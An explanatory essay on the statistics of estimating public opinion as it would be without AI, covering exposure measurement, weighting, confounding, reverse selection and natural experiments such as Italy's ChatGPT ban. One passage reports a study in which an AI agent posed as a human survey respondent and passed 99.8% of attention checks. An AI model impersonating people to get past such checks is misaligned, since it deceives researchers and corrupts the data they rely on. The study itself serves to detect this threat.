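A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. Suppose each conversation has a 3.3% chance of being political, independently of the others. Someone who has had 50 conversations then has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.967^50) of having had at least one political conversation. But a few enthusiasts could instead account for nearly all the political conversations, and most users would have had none. An analyst deciding whether ordinary chatbot use should count as political exposure needs to know which case is closer to the truth, and can't learn that from a count of conversations.

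### Different products and personalised answers

Two people who ask a chatbot the same political question may also receive quite different treatments. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI products on voters' questions in October 2026. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of the tests ran through a programming interface where some of its safeguards may have been inactive. The testers replied that they had made their own comparison with the web version and found similar results. People partly choose which product they use, and their politics may affect that choice.

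The same product can also behave differently from one conversation to the next. In a Yale study of about 2,500 weekly chatbot users, described in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, participants asked about Senate races in their own words. After participants shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. When they asked for a recommendation without giving their views, only Grok named a candidate with any regularity, in 14% of conversations.

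At about the same time, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) found that ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers to questions such as whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. The audit ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections, with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The Princeton questions were fixed and stated a single priority, whereas the Yale participants could explain their positions at length, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

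The audit was designed mainly to test whether ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations with a person changes what it tells them about politics. Participants installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT the same questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory. The researchers needed to ask each question twice under each setting to separate the effect of memory from the variation in ChatGPT's answers that occurs even when nothing has changed.

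With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The shift was 0.11 towards the Democratic side for Democrats and 0.08 towards the Republican side for Republicans, though the Republican result was not statistically clear on its own. This small average combines shifts in both directions. Turning memory on moved the answer at least a full point closer to the user's party in 19% of comparisons, and at least that far in the other direction in 14%.

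The researchers call these results preliminary, and the evidence weakened slightly when they repeated the audit. In Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), 167 users from the same states put similar questions to ChatGPT about a week after the vote. With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's party by 0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.07). ChatGPT had also become more willing to recommend candidates, naming a better match in 34 of 616 answers, equally often with memory on and off. The end of the election or the questions' change to the past tense could explain this. The audits measured slant in the answers, not whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

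If personalisation of this kind affects opinions, the treatment a person receives depends on the views they already held. Y(1) is then the answer a Democrat would give after reading text that leans slightly towards Democrats, or a Republican after reading text that leans slightly towards Republicans. Experiments that give every participant the same chatbot, with no memory of them, measure the effect of a different treatment.

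An average can then hide the whole effect. Suppose that in each age group of the 10,000-person example, half the users belong to a party that favours the policy and half to a party that opposes it. Tailored answers raise support by 10 points among the first half and lower it by 10 points among the second. Support is 50% both before and after weighting, and the analyst correctly reports that AI has not changed the total. But the gap between the two parties' users has widened by 20 points. The analyst could detect this by estimating each party's no-AI opinions separately, if the survey records which party people belonged to before they started using AI.

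### Exposed people among the non-users

Some recorded non-users have had contact with AI, which is the more damaging problem for the no-AI distribution. Suppose the survey of 10,000 people asks only about chatbots, but half the recorded non-users in each age group read AI summaries in search results. The summaries raise these readers' support for the policy by 10 points, the same amount that chatbots raise users' support.

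| Group | People | Support without AI | Support in the survey | Supporters in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger chatbot users | 4,000 | 60% | 70% | 2,800 |
| Younger summary readers, recorded as non-users | 500 | 60% | 70% | 350 |
| Younger people with no contact | 500 | 60% | 60% | 300 |
| Older chatbot users | 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 500 |
| Older summary readers, recorded as non-users | 2,000 | 40% | 50% | 1,000 |
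| Older people with no contact | 2,000 | 40% | 40% | 800 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 50% | 57.5% | 5,750 |

The analyst cannot tell the summary readers from the people with no contact. Among recorded non-users, 65% of younger people and 45% of older people are in support, so weighting the two age groups equally gives 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 45% = 55%. AI appears to have raised support by 2.5 points, from 55% to 57.5%, but it actually raised support by 7.5 points.

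If a share m of the recorded non-users in every age group is exposed to AI, and exposure moves their support by d points, the weighted estimate is off by m × d points. The error moves the estimate towards the observed result, so the analyst underestimates AI's influence. This exposure also adds to AI's real effect, so the analyst finds an even smaller share of that effect.

| Recorded non-users who read summaries | Survey result | Weighted estimate | Actual effect of AI | Effect found |
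|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| A fifth | 56% | 52% | 6 points | 4 points |
| Half | 57.5% | 55% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 60% | 58% | 56% | 8 points | 2 points |

The February survey's totals are consistent with any exposure rate among non-users from about a fifth upwards, so the analyst could be missing a third of the effect or three-quarters of it. These figures depend on assuming that a summary is as persuasive as a chatbot, which nobody has shown. If summaries moved opinion by only 2 points, the weighted estimate with half the non-users exposed would be 51%, which many analysts would accept.

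The pattern resembles the spillover example, except that spillover reached every non-user, and here some non-users have had no contact at all. A further survey question could identify them. The analyst would then count each of the 500 younger people with no contact as 10 people and each of the 2,000 older ones as 2.5. That gives 3,000 + 2,000 = 5,000 supporters, or 50%, but the estimate relies on half as many answers.

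Counting unexposed people as exposed does much less harm. Suppose that in the original example, a quarter of the recorded users in each age group had no real contact with AI, perhaps because they opened a chatbot once and typed nothing of consequence. Their support is still 60% or 40%, depending on age group, so the survey shows 53.75% instead of 55%. The recorded non-users are all unexposed, so weighting still returns 50%, and the difference of 3.75 points is exactly AI's effect. An analyst in doubt should therefore count a person as exposed, including the 10% who aren't sure whether they read AI summaries. But counting too many people as exposed leaves very few non-users, and they may be unusual.

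### Self-reports and logs

Unlike survey questions, records of what people did on their devices don't depend on them noticing and remembering their contact with AI. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) examines log data from a distance university with 77,543 enrolled students, and notes that earlier studies of chatbots in education relied mostly on students' self-reports. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) identifies ChatGPT use from households' internet browsing, and compares what people browse around the time they use it with the browsing of similar households that never use it.

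Neither study compares the logs with the same people's survey answers, a comparison an analyst would need to estimate m. Logs are also incomplete. A university's records cover only its own assistant, not the chatbots students use elsewhere. Household browsing records don't show which member was typing, and a page visit doesn't show whether the person read the AI summary on it.

A better study would ask people about their AI use and then, with their consent, record it for several weeks. The Princeton audit shows that some people will let researchers install software that works inside their accounts. The most useful participants would be those who say they don't use AI, because exposure among them causes the error. They have no chatbot account to connect, so researchers would have to record their searches and look for AI summaries in the results.

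### Survey answers written by AI

AI can also alter survey data by writing the answers, without changing anyone's opinion. A respondent may paste the questions into a chatbot and copy its replies, or a program may fill in the whole questionnaire while posing as a person. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of the attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

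AI can change a survey answer by changing the respondent's mind or by writing the answer for them. The survey accurately records the person's current opinion in the first case, but in the second the outcome Y is measured with error and the opinion may not have changed. Analysts can't distinguish the two by adjustment. In the original example, AI raised support among users by persuading some of them. The survey data would be identical if AI had persuaded nobody, but enough users had let a chatbot write their answers to raise users' recorded support by 10 points. Weighting would still give the correct no-AI figure of 50%, but the analyst would report that public support had risen to 55% when it was still 50%.

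AI-written answers among the recorded non-users also bias the no-AI estimate, because a program posing as a person can answer that it never uses AI. Suppose that AI has changed nobody's opinion, but programs have written 10% of the answers in every group, all in favor of the policy. Recorded support is then 0.9 × 60% + 10% = 64% among younger non-users and 0.9 × 40% + 10% = 46% among older non-users. Weighting these gives 55%, the same as the whole survey, so the analyst finds no AI influence and accepts 55% as people's real level of support.

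No definition of exposure solves this, because the exposure status recorded with a false answer is also false. Researchers need to verify that respondents are real and answering for themselves, for example by interviewing some in person and comparing the results. Survey panels that recruit people from a random sample of addresses are harder for programs to enter than panels anyone can join online, but their members can still ask a chatbot what to say.

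## When users and non-users can be compared

Even if a survey records everyone's exposure correctly and nobody's AI use affects anyone else, adjustment fails if users would have held different opinions from similar non-users anyway. Ignorability rules this out, and the original 10,000-person example meets it within each age group. Let X be the variables the analyst adjusts for and x one combination of their values, such as "younger". Ignorability requires

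P(Y(0) ≤ y | A = 1, X = x) = P(Y(0) ≤ y | A = 0, X = x)

for every stratum x and every answer y. The survey's answers are numbered here, for example 0 for oppose and 1 for support. The left side is the share of users in a stratum who would give answer y or a lower one without AI, which nobody can observe. The right side is the same share among non-users.

Many studies assume more than this. In *Close Enough?*, a study of advertising on Facebook, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) assume that both potential outcomes are unrelated to exposure within each stratum. Estimating the no-AI distribution requires this only of Y(0), so users and non-users may differ in how they would respond to AI. The estimate of 50% is correct even if chatbots attract the people they persuade most easily.

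### From non-users' answers to the whole population

The adjustment formula follows in three steps. The first splits the population into strata:

P(Y(0) ≤ y) = Σx P(Y(0) ≤ y | X = x) P(X = x)

This is the averaging rule from the original example, and it assumes nothing about AI.

The second step replaces everyone in a stratum with its non-users:

P(Y(0) ≤ y) = Σx P(Y(0) ≤ y | A = 0, X = x) P(X = x)

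Under ignorability, the non-users' share in a stratum equals the users' share, so it can be used as the share for the whole stratum. This also requires positivity, because a stratum without non-users has no non-user share to put into the formula.

The third step replaces the non-users' no-AI opinions with the answers they gave:

P(Y(0) ≤ y) = Σx P(Y ≤ y | A = 0, X = x) P(X = x)

Under consistency and no interference, a non-user's survey answer is the one that person would give in a society without AI. Every term on the right-hand side can therefore be estimated from data. In the original example, 40% of younger non-users and 60% of older non-users oppose the policy, so the share opposed without AI is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 50%.

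Inverse probability weighting is the same formula in another form:

P(Y(0) ≤ y) = E[ 1(A = 0) × 1(Y ≤ y) / P(A = 0 | X) ]

Here E means the average over the whole population, and 1(...) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Within a stratum, the average of the numerator is the share of people who are non-users multiplied by the share of non-users who answer y or lower. Dividing by the share who are non-users leaves the share of non-users who answer y or lower, which the third step used. In the original example, the weights are again 5 and 1.25.

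Neither form uses the users' answers, so a stratum without any users causes no problem. Everyone in it has already given their no-AI opinion, and each counts as one person. Gordon and colleagues, like most researchers who estimate effects, assume that every kind of person has some chance of exposure and some chance of non-exposure. Estimating the no-AI distribution requires only the assumption about non-exposure.

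### Samples, survey weights and demographics

A representative sample does not guarantee ignorability. In the 10,000-person example, the sample is perfectly representative because everyone answers the survey, yet the non-users' 44% support is still 6 points too low. A representative sample gives the analyst the right population shares, P(X = x), but the users in it may still differ from the non-users.

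Survey weights alone don't remove AI's influence either. Suppose that only half the younger adults had answered, leaving 2,500 younger and 5,000 older respondents. A pollster would count each younger respondent twice, which restores the full survey's 55%, but that figure still includes AI's influence. To remove it, the analyst has to multiply each non-user's survey weight by the weight for non-use. Each of the 500 younger non-users then counts as 2 × 5 = 10 people.

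Controlling for demographics may not be enough to make users and non-users comparable. Suppose half of each age group lives in a city, and city residents are more likely to use AI and would be more likely to support the policy even without using it. The totals for each age group are the same as before.

| Group | People | Users | Non-users | Support without AI | Supporters among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
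| Younger, city | 2,500 | 2,250 | 250 | 68% | 170 |
| Younger, country | 2,500 | 1,750 | 750 | 52% | 390 |
| Older, city | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 48% | 720 |
| Older, country | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 32% | 800 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 2,080 |

An analyst who adjusts only for age finds 56% support among younger non-users and 38% among older ones, and so estimates that support without AI would be 47%. AI still raises users' support by 10 points, so the survey still shows 55%. The analyst therefore reports an effect of 8 points when the true effect is 5. Adjusting for both age and place gives the correct estimate of support without AI, (68% + 52% + 48% + 32%) / 4 = 50%, even though one of the four strata has no users.

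### Two countries with the same survey

The analyst who recorded only age cannot discover the mistake from the survey. The table below compares the country just described, country A, with country B. In country B, users and non-users of the same age would hold the same opinions without AI, but AI affects users more strongly than in country A.

| Group | Support in both surveys | Support without AI, country A | Support without AI, country B |
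|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Younger non-users | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Older users | 58% | 48% | 38% |
| Older non-users | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Everyone | 55% | 50% | 47% |

The surveys are identical in every row, so no calculation on them can show which country the analyst is in. Adjusting for age gives 47% in both, but that is correct only in country B. Interviewing a million more people would narrow the margin of error around 47% without moving the estimate towards 50%.

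More advanced estimators don't help with this. A doubly robust estimate averages a model's predictions of each person's no-AI opinion, then corrects that average using the non-users' prediction errors, weighted by how rare non-users are in each stratum. In country A, an analyst with data only on age could have perfect models of both non-users' opinions and AI use by age. The predictions would average 47% and the prediction errors would average zero, so the estimate would be 47%. That estimate is wrong because a variable is missing, even though both models are right.

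Machine learning has the same limit. It can find complicated patterns among thousands of recorded variables that a simple regression would miss, and some of those variables may predict an unrecorded one. Commuting times, for example, might predict fairly well who lives in a city. But if nothing recorded is related to where people live, a more flexible model can only estimate the 47% more accurately.

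### Which variables to adjust for

The data can't show whether a set of variables is sufficient, so the analyst has to argue that it is from knowledge of why people use AI and how they form opinions. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) work out which variables to include using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. They argue that standard textbooks can give the false impression that adding more variables is always better.

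The most important variables to adjust for are those that affect both AI use and opinion, such as living in a city in country A. Adjusting for a variable that doesn't affect both can also remove bias. If city people use AI more only because more of them have office jobs, adjusting for occupation removes the bias from city living, even if occupation has no effect on opinion. This is useful when the common cause is hard to measure. Adjusting for variables that affect opinion but not AI use doesn't change the bias, but it can make the estimate more precise. Car ownership might be one such variable in a survey about road tolls.

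Adjusting for a variable that affects AI use but not opinion can make the estimate worse. In a version of the example without age groups, half of the 10,000 people live in a city and half live in the country. Without AI, 60% of the city group and 40% of the country group would support the policy. The survey does not record where people live. Employers have given half of each group a free chatbot for reasons unrelated to opinion.

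| | City non-users | Country non-users | Support among non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free chatbot | 1,500 | 2,250 | 48% |
| Free chatbot | 250 | 1,000 | 44% |
| Everyone | 1,750 | 3,250 | 47% |

True support without AI would be 50%. Support among all non-users is 47%, an error of 3 points. Adjusting for the free chatbot averages 48% and 44% to get 46%, which increases the error to 4 points. People who don't use a chatbot they were given for free are unusual, and four in five of them live in the countryside. The adjustment increases the error because it counts each of them as four people.

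Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification and show that it always occurs in linear models with this structure. If the analyst had recorded where people live and adjusted for it, adjusting for the free chatbot as well would cause no bias but would make the estimate less precise. The risk is greatest when software selects the variables that best predict AI use, because these are likely to include ones like the free chatbot. In practice, good predictors of exposure are often common causes too. One of the two methods that Gordon and colleagues tested gave more accurate estimates where the model predicted exposure better.

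Adjusting for a variable can also bias the comparison if the variable has two separate causes. Suppose people go to public talks on a technology policy either because they like gadgets or because they follow politics. Half the population likes gadgets and, independently, half follows politics. Liking gadgets raises AI use from 20% to 80% but doesn't affect support for the policy. Without AI, following politics raises support from 40% to 60%, and it doesn't affect AI use.

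Non-users are then no more or less political than users, and their unadjusted support of 50% is correct. Now suppose the analyst adjusts for attending talks, which everyone with either interest does. Attendees who don't use AI mostly don't like gadgets, so most of them must have come for the politics. Their support is about 56.7%, while it is 40% among the quarter of the population who stay at home. The adjusted estimate is 0.75 × 56.7% + 0.25 × 40% = 52.5%, so the adjustment introduces an error of 2.5 points.

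Statisticians call attending talks a collider, because two causal arrows meet at it. Cinelli and colleagues give friendship as another example. People may become friends because of characteristics that also make them active in their communities, so researchers who study only friends can mistake these similarities for influence. Adjusting for a collider can cause bias even if it was measured before people started using AI. If the talks also changed people's opinions directly, leaving attendance out would cause one bias and including it would cause another, and Cinelli and colleagues show that you can't tell from the diagram alone which bias is larger.

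Clear-cut colliders are probably rarer in opinion surveys than unrecorded common causes, so analysts should usually worry more about leaving variables out than about including too many. Age, education, occupation, where people live, interest in politics, news habits and earlier views on the question all plausibly affect both AI use and opinion. The survey needs to record these as they were before people started using AI, because AI may have changed some of them since.

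### More than the average answer

A regression that predicts the average answer, which many analysts would fit, can miss AI's influence entirely. Suppose the survey offers three answers, scored 1 for oppose, 2 for neutral and 3 for support.

| Group | Oppose | Neutral | Support | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the survey | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Younger non-users | 20% | 40% | 40% | 2.2 |
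| Older non-users | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.8 |
| Non-users, weighted to the population | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.0 |

The average is 2.0 with or without AI, so a regression that compares averages finds no effect. But AI has raised the neutral share from 40% to 60% and cut the share on each side from 30% to 20%. A developer who wants a model to reproduce the spread of views needs the 30/40/30 split that would exist without AI. The average isn't enough, because a population where everybody is neutral would also average 2.0.

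The formula derived above avoids this because it gives the share at or below each possible answer. Without AI, 30% would score 1 and 70% would score 2 or less, compared with 20% and 80% in the survey. Two methods from labour economics estimate whole distributions like these when there are too many variables to tabulate.

DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux developed the first in a 1996 study of American wages. They asked what the distribution of wages in 1988 would have looked like if workers' characteristics had stayed as they were in 1979, and answered by giving more weight to the kinds of worker who had been more common in 1979. For AI, the analyst gives more weight to the kinds of non-user who are more common among users. A non-user stands in for

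P(A = 1 | X) / P(A = 0 | X)

users, which is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 for a younger non-user and 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for an older one. Adding each non-user's own answer gives 5 and 1.25, the weights from the original example. The same weights work for every answer and every question in the survey, as long as the same variables make users and non-users comparable on each question. A question about road tolls may need variables that a question about immigration does not.

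Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly set out the theory for a second method, distribution regression, in 2013. The analyst fits a separate regression at each cut-off on the answer scale. With three answers, one regression predicts whether a non-user scores 1 and another whether they score 2 or less. The analyst then uses each regression to predict a probability for everyone in the population, including users, and averages the predictions. Age can matter a lot at one cut-off and little at another, which a single regression for the average cannot show. On a scale from 0 to 100 there may be dozens of cut-offs, and the predictions can be inconsistent, such as more people scoring below 40 than below 41. Analysts correct this by sorting the predicted shares into ascending order.

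Reweighting is simpler when a survey has many questions, and distribution regression usually works better when some weights would be very large. Both methods require the same assumption about non-users.

### Adjusted estimates compared with experiments

Researchers can test how well adjustment works when an experiment has already measured the effect. They set aside the experiment's control group, estimate the effect again by comparing people who happened to be exposed with people who were not, and check how close this estimate is to the experimental one.

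Gordon and colleagues studied 663 Facebook advertising experiments that started in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the advertisement, or a control group, which could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. Within the test group, the researchers compared people who saw the advertisement with those who didn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 variables, including age, interests, activity on Facebook, recent dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's prediction of how the person would respond.

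They tried two methods. Propensity score stratification estimates each person's probability of seeing the advertisement and compares people with similar probabilities. Double machine learning combines flexible models of exposure and outcome, fits them on one part of the data and applies them to another. The table shows the median increase in each outcome among people who saw the advertisement.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score stratification |
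|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually came closer to the truth than an unadjusted comparison, but still overestimated the effect by a wide margin because they underestimated what people would have done without the advertisement. If 129 people viewed the page after seeing the advertisement and the true increase was 29%, 100 of them would have viewed the page anyway. An estimated increase of 83% implies that only about 70 would have.

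Gordon and colleagues blame the errors more on missing data than on the models. Each time Facebook can show someone an advertisement, it holds an auction using information that changes from moment to moment and that it doesn't keep. People who spend more time online are also more likely both to see an advertisement and to buy something. The errors were larger where fewer people were unexposed, and where advertisers targeted people who had probably dealt with them before.

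These percentages would not carry over to opinions. Few people buy any given product, so a small error in the number who would have bought it anyway becomes a large error in the percentage increase. Support for a policy is often near 50%, where an estimate cannot be wrong by a factor of three. How people came to be exposed is more relevant. Search companies decide which searches get an AI summary, and social media companies decide who sees which AI-written post, much as Facebook decides who sees an advertisement. An analyst outside these companies will have far fewer than 5,000 variables. Opening a chatbot is more of a personal choice, so researchers can at least survey people about their reasons.

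Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, had more success. They studied whether seeing a friend share a link on Facebook makes people share it themselves. An experiment that randomly hid some of these posts provided 220 million observations of whether a person shared a particular link. The researchers replaced the experiment's control group with 677 million observations of people who had not seen a friend share the link for ordinary reasons, rather than because the experiment hid the post, and reweighted them to resemble the people who had. The rate of sharing among people who saw the post was the same in both analyses, about 130 per 100,000, so the comparison directly tests how well adjustment estimates how often those people would have shared the link if they had not seen the post.

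| Adjusted for | Estimated sharing without exposure, per 100,000 | How many times exposure multiplies sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.6 | 28.5 |
| Age and gender | 5.8 | 22 |
| Age, gender and general activity on Facebook | 6.5 | 20 |
| Age, gender and earlier sharing from the same website | 14.7 | 8.9 |
| All 3,719 variables | 17.5 | 7.4 |
| Experiment | 19.2 | 6.8 |

Eckles and Bakshy found that adjusting for demographics removed little of the bias. A single variable, how often the person had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, accounted for most of the reduction. Adjusting for all 3,719 variables removed 97% of the bias, and the remainder could have been due to chance.

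For an opinion survey, this suggests that adjusting for a person's earlier answer to the same question reduces bias more than adjusting for a long list of demographics. It also suggests that adjustment will work poorly when there is little earlier behaviour to adjust for. Every estimate was badly biased for links to websites that few people had shared before, and opinions about a newly proposed law would have the same problem. Even when data on earlier behaviour exist, adjusting for them is not always enough. Gordon and colleagues also adjusted for people's dealings with the advertiser up to a month back, and their estimates were still far off.

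Another design could test adjustment for AI use more directly. Eckles and Bakshy describe studies that randomly split people into two arms, one in which researchers assign each person an activity at random and one in which people choose for themselves. The first arm gives the true effect, and the second shows whether adjustment can recover it. Two such studies, in which students did mathematics or vocabulary exercises, concluded that adjustment worked well. But they had only 445 and 202 participants, and Eckles and Bakshy point out that these were too few to show that there was any bias to remove. An AI version would randomly assign some people to use or avoid a chatbot for several months, let others choose, and then survey everyone's opinions. It would need thousands of participants, and many of those told to avoid AI might use it anyway.

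### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Sometimes an outside decision changes who can use AI for reasons unrelated to people's opinions. Like the free chatbot, such a decision is a poor variable to adjust for, but it lets researchers compare people who lost access with people who kept it. On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban in late April. Researchers compared the change in Italy with the change in countries without a ban over the same weeks. This method, known as difference-in-differences, doesn't require Italians to be similar to other people, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban.

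The studies measured software development using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users and found that Italians' software releases fell by about 50% for two working days. They later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced programmers did slightly less routine work.

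Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks instead of a few days, and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, with the largest gains among beginners. The two teams used different measures, periods and comparison countries. An outside decision such as a ban removes the problem of self-selection, but their disagreement shows that analysts' choices can still reverse a result.

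People in Italy also still had access to AI during the ban. Other systems, including Claude, Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available. Online guides to evading the block mostly recommended a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first study, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index on the first working day of the ban. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 9% over the week. People who searched for a VPN did not necessarily use one, and Bonabi and colleagues argue from further checks that evasion had little effect on their estimates.

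None of these studies measured opinions, and the ban probably affected too few people, for too short a time, for surveys to detect a change in opinion. ChatGPT was only four months old. Suppose that 10% of Italian adults used it, that it had raised their support for some policy by 5 points, and that half of that increase faded during the ban. National support would have fallen by 0.25 points. A comparison using surveys of 1,000 people each, in Italy and in another country, before and during the ban, has a margin of error of about 6 points.

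Italy's ban on ChatGPT covered the whole country, so in principle it would also have reduced AI's influence on Italians who never used ChatGPT. A comparison of users and non-users within Italy would miss that effect. But text ChatGPT had already written stayed online, and people kept opinions they had already formed with its help. The ban was also in the news, so any change in Italians' answers to questions about technology or privacy could have come from the coverage instead of the loss of access.

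## When existing views decide who uses AI

People's opinions can affect whether and how they use AI, so users and non-users may disagree before AI has influenced anyone. This problem, called reverse selection, breaks ignorability as any unrecorded common cause would. Here the unrecorded cause is the person's own earlier opinion, which affects both their AI use and the answer they give today. If users support a policy more than non-users of the same age, AI may have persuaded them, or supporters may have been more likely to start using AI, and a single survey can't show which happened.

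People's existing views can influence whether they use AI, which product they choose and what they ask it. Somebody who distrusts AI companies may refuse to use any chatbot. A conservative may choose a chatbot with a conservative reputation. A supporter of a policy may ask for arguments in its favour, while an opponent may ask what it will cost.

Of these, only adoption directly biases the estimate of opinion without AI, because that estimate uses only non-users' answers. But what counts as adoption depends on how exposure is defined. If exposure means using one particular product, people who chose a rival product count as non-users. If it means asking AI about politics, so do people who use AI but never ask it about politics. Under narrow definitions, existing opinions can therefore affect who counts as a user in more ways.

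### The example with no AI effect

Suppose AI has changed nobody's opinion in the 10,000-person example. Support is 60% among younger adults and 40% among older ones. But supporters are more likely than opponents to use AI, as might happen if the policy were public funding for data centres. Among younger adults, 90% of supporters and 65% of opponents use AI. Among older adults, 35% of supporters and 10% of opponents do.

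| Group | People | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger supporters | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 |
| Younger opponents | 2,000 | 1,300 | 700 |
| Older supporters | 2,000 | 700 | 1,300 |
| Older opponents | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

As in the original example, 80% of younger adults and 20% of older adults use AI. The survey finds 5,000 supporters, or 50%, which is the correct figure for support without AI.

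An analyst who adjusts for age finds 30% support among younger non-users (300 of 1,000) and 32.5% among older non-users (1,300 of 4,000). The adjusted estimate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 32.5% = 31.25%, so the analyst reports that AI has raised support by 18.75 points. In fact AI has had no effect, and the unadjusted figure of 50% is correct.

In both age groups, support is 37.5 points higher among users than non-users (67.5% against 30% for the younger, 70% against 32.5% for the older). Adjustment gives users the same rate of support as non-users in their age group, which is 37.5 points too low. Since users are half the population, the overall estimate is 18.75 points too low. More generally, if a share p of the population uses AI and, without AI, users would be on average g points more supportive than similar non-users, the adjusted estimate is too low by p × g points.

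If AI raises users' support by an average of d points, the unadjusted survey is too high by p × d, where p is the share of respondents who use AI. Adjustment therefore improves on the raw survey only if g, the difference between the earlier views of users and similar non-users, is smaller than d, ignoring their signs. That condition is hard to meet if AI's lasting effects are small. The same rule holds for average scores. In the persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect at the follow-up was 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. With an effect of that size, a g of 3 points would make the adjusted survey less accurate than the raw one.

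Reverse selection can also hide a real effect. If users start out 10 points less supportive than similar non-users and AI raises their support by 10 points, the two groups give the same answers and the analyst finds no influence. The error also grows as more people use AI. The gap of 37.5 points makes the estimate 30 points too low for younger adults, 80% of whom use AI, but only 7.5 points too low for older adults.

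### Evidence on who uses AI

Studies of how politics affects AI use seem to conflict, partly because they count different kinds of use. The best data on party come from the workplace. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) used a Gallup panel of US workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026. The gap became statistically insignificant when they controlled for education, and it reversed when they also controlled for occupation and industry. In an earlier version of the paper, covering 2024 and 2025, 57% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans had a college degree.

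This helps an analyst who can adjust for education and occupation, but it doesn't rule out reverse selection. Employers influence which tools people use at work, and people may behave differently when they choose for themselves at home. Bloom and Makridis assigned independents to the party they had most recently named and dropped those who had only ever called themselves independent, which removed about a third of the responses. Party is also a rough guide to someone's view of a particular policy. If the supporters and opponents in the example above were evenly divided between two parties, the parties would have equal rates of AI use, but the adjusted estimate would still be 18.75 points too low.

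Political use of AI depends more clearly on people's existing habits. Louise Luxton and Timea Balogh of the University of Strathclyde surveyed 5,113 people in the UK, Denmark and Germany. They found that people who used AI for political purposes tended to be more engaged in politics and to trust traditional media more. According to the Armenian website mitk.am, they had expected people who had lost faith in newspapers and television to turn to chatbots. Only about 9.6% of respondents said they used AI because they distrusted other sources. Many used it to check claims they had seen elsewhere.

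A separate survey gives more support to the idea that distrust matters. *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, by Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, reports that, in the week before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election, nearly a quarter of Scots considered AI more reliable and less biased than other sources. Both surveys may be right, since people can trust newspapers in general and still think a chatbot is less biased. Together, they suggest that analysts should record both political interest and trust in the media, because either could influence both AI use and opinion.

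People with strong views also seem to use AI more, whichever side they are on. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes an international survey by the Reuters Institute in which 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, compared with 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Amy Ross Arguedas, one of the researchers, attributes this to greater interest in news. Among self-described news lovers, 18% used chatbots for news, while 7% of casual consumers did.

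This kind of selection may leave the average opinion unchanged while distorting the spread. Suppose 15% of people strongly support a policy, 15% strongly oppose it and 70% are in between. AI changes nobody's mind, but 75% of people at each extreme use it, compared with 50% of the rest. Among non-users, about 9% are at each extreme and 82% are in between. An analyst who treated non-users' opinions as those the country would hold without AI would conclude that AI had polarised it, raising the share at each extreme from 9% to 15%. At the Reuters Institute's rates of use, the distortion would be less than one percentage point, because most people with extreme views do not use AI.

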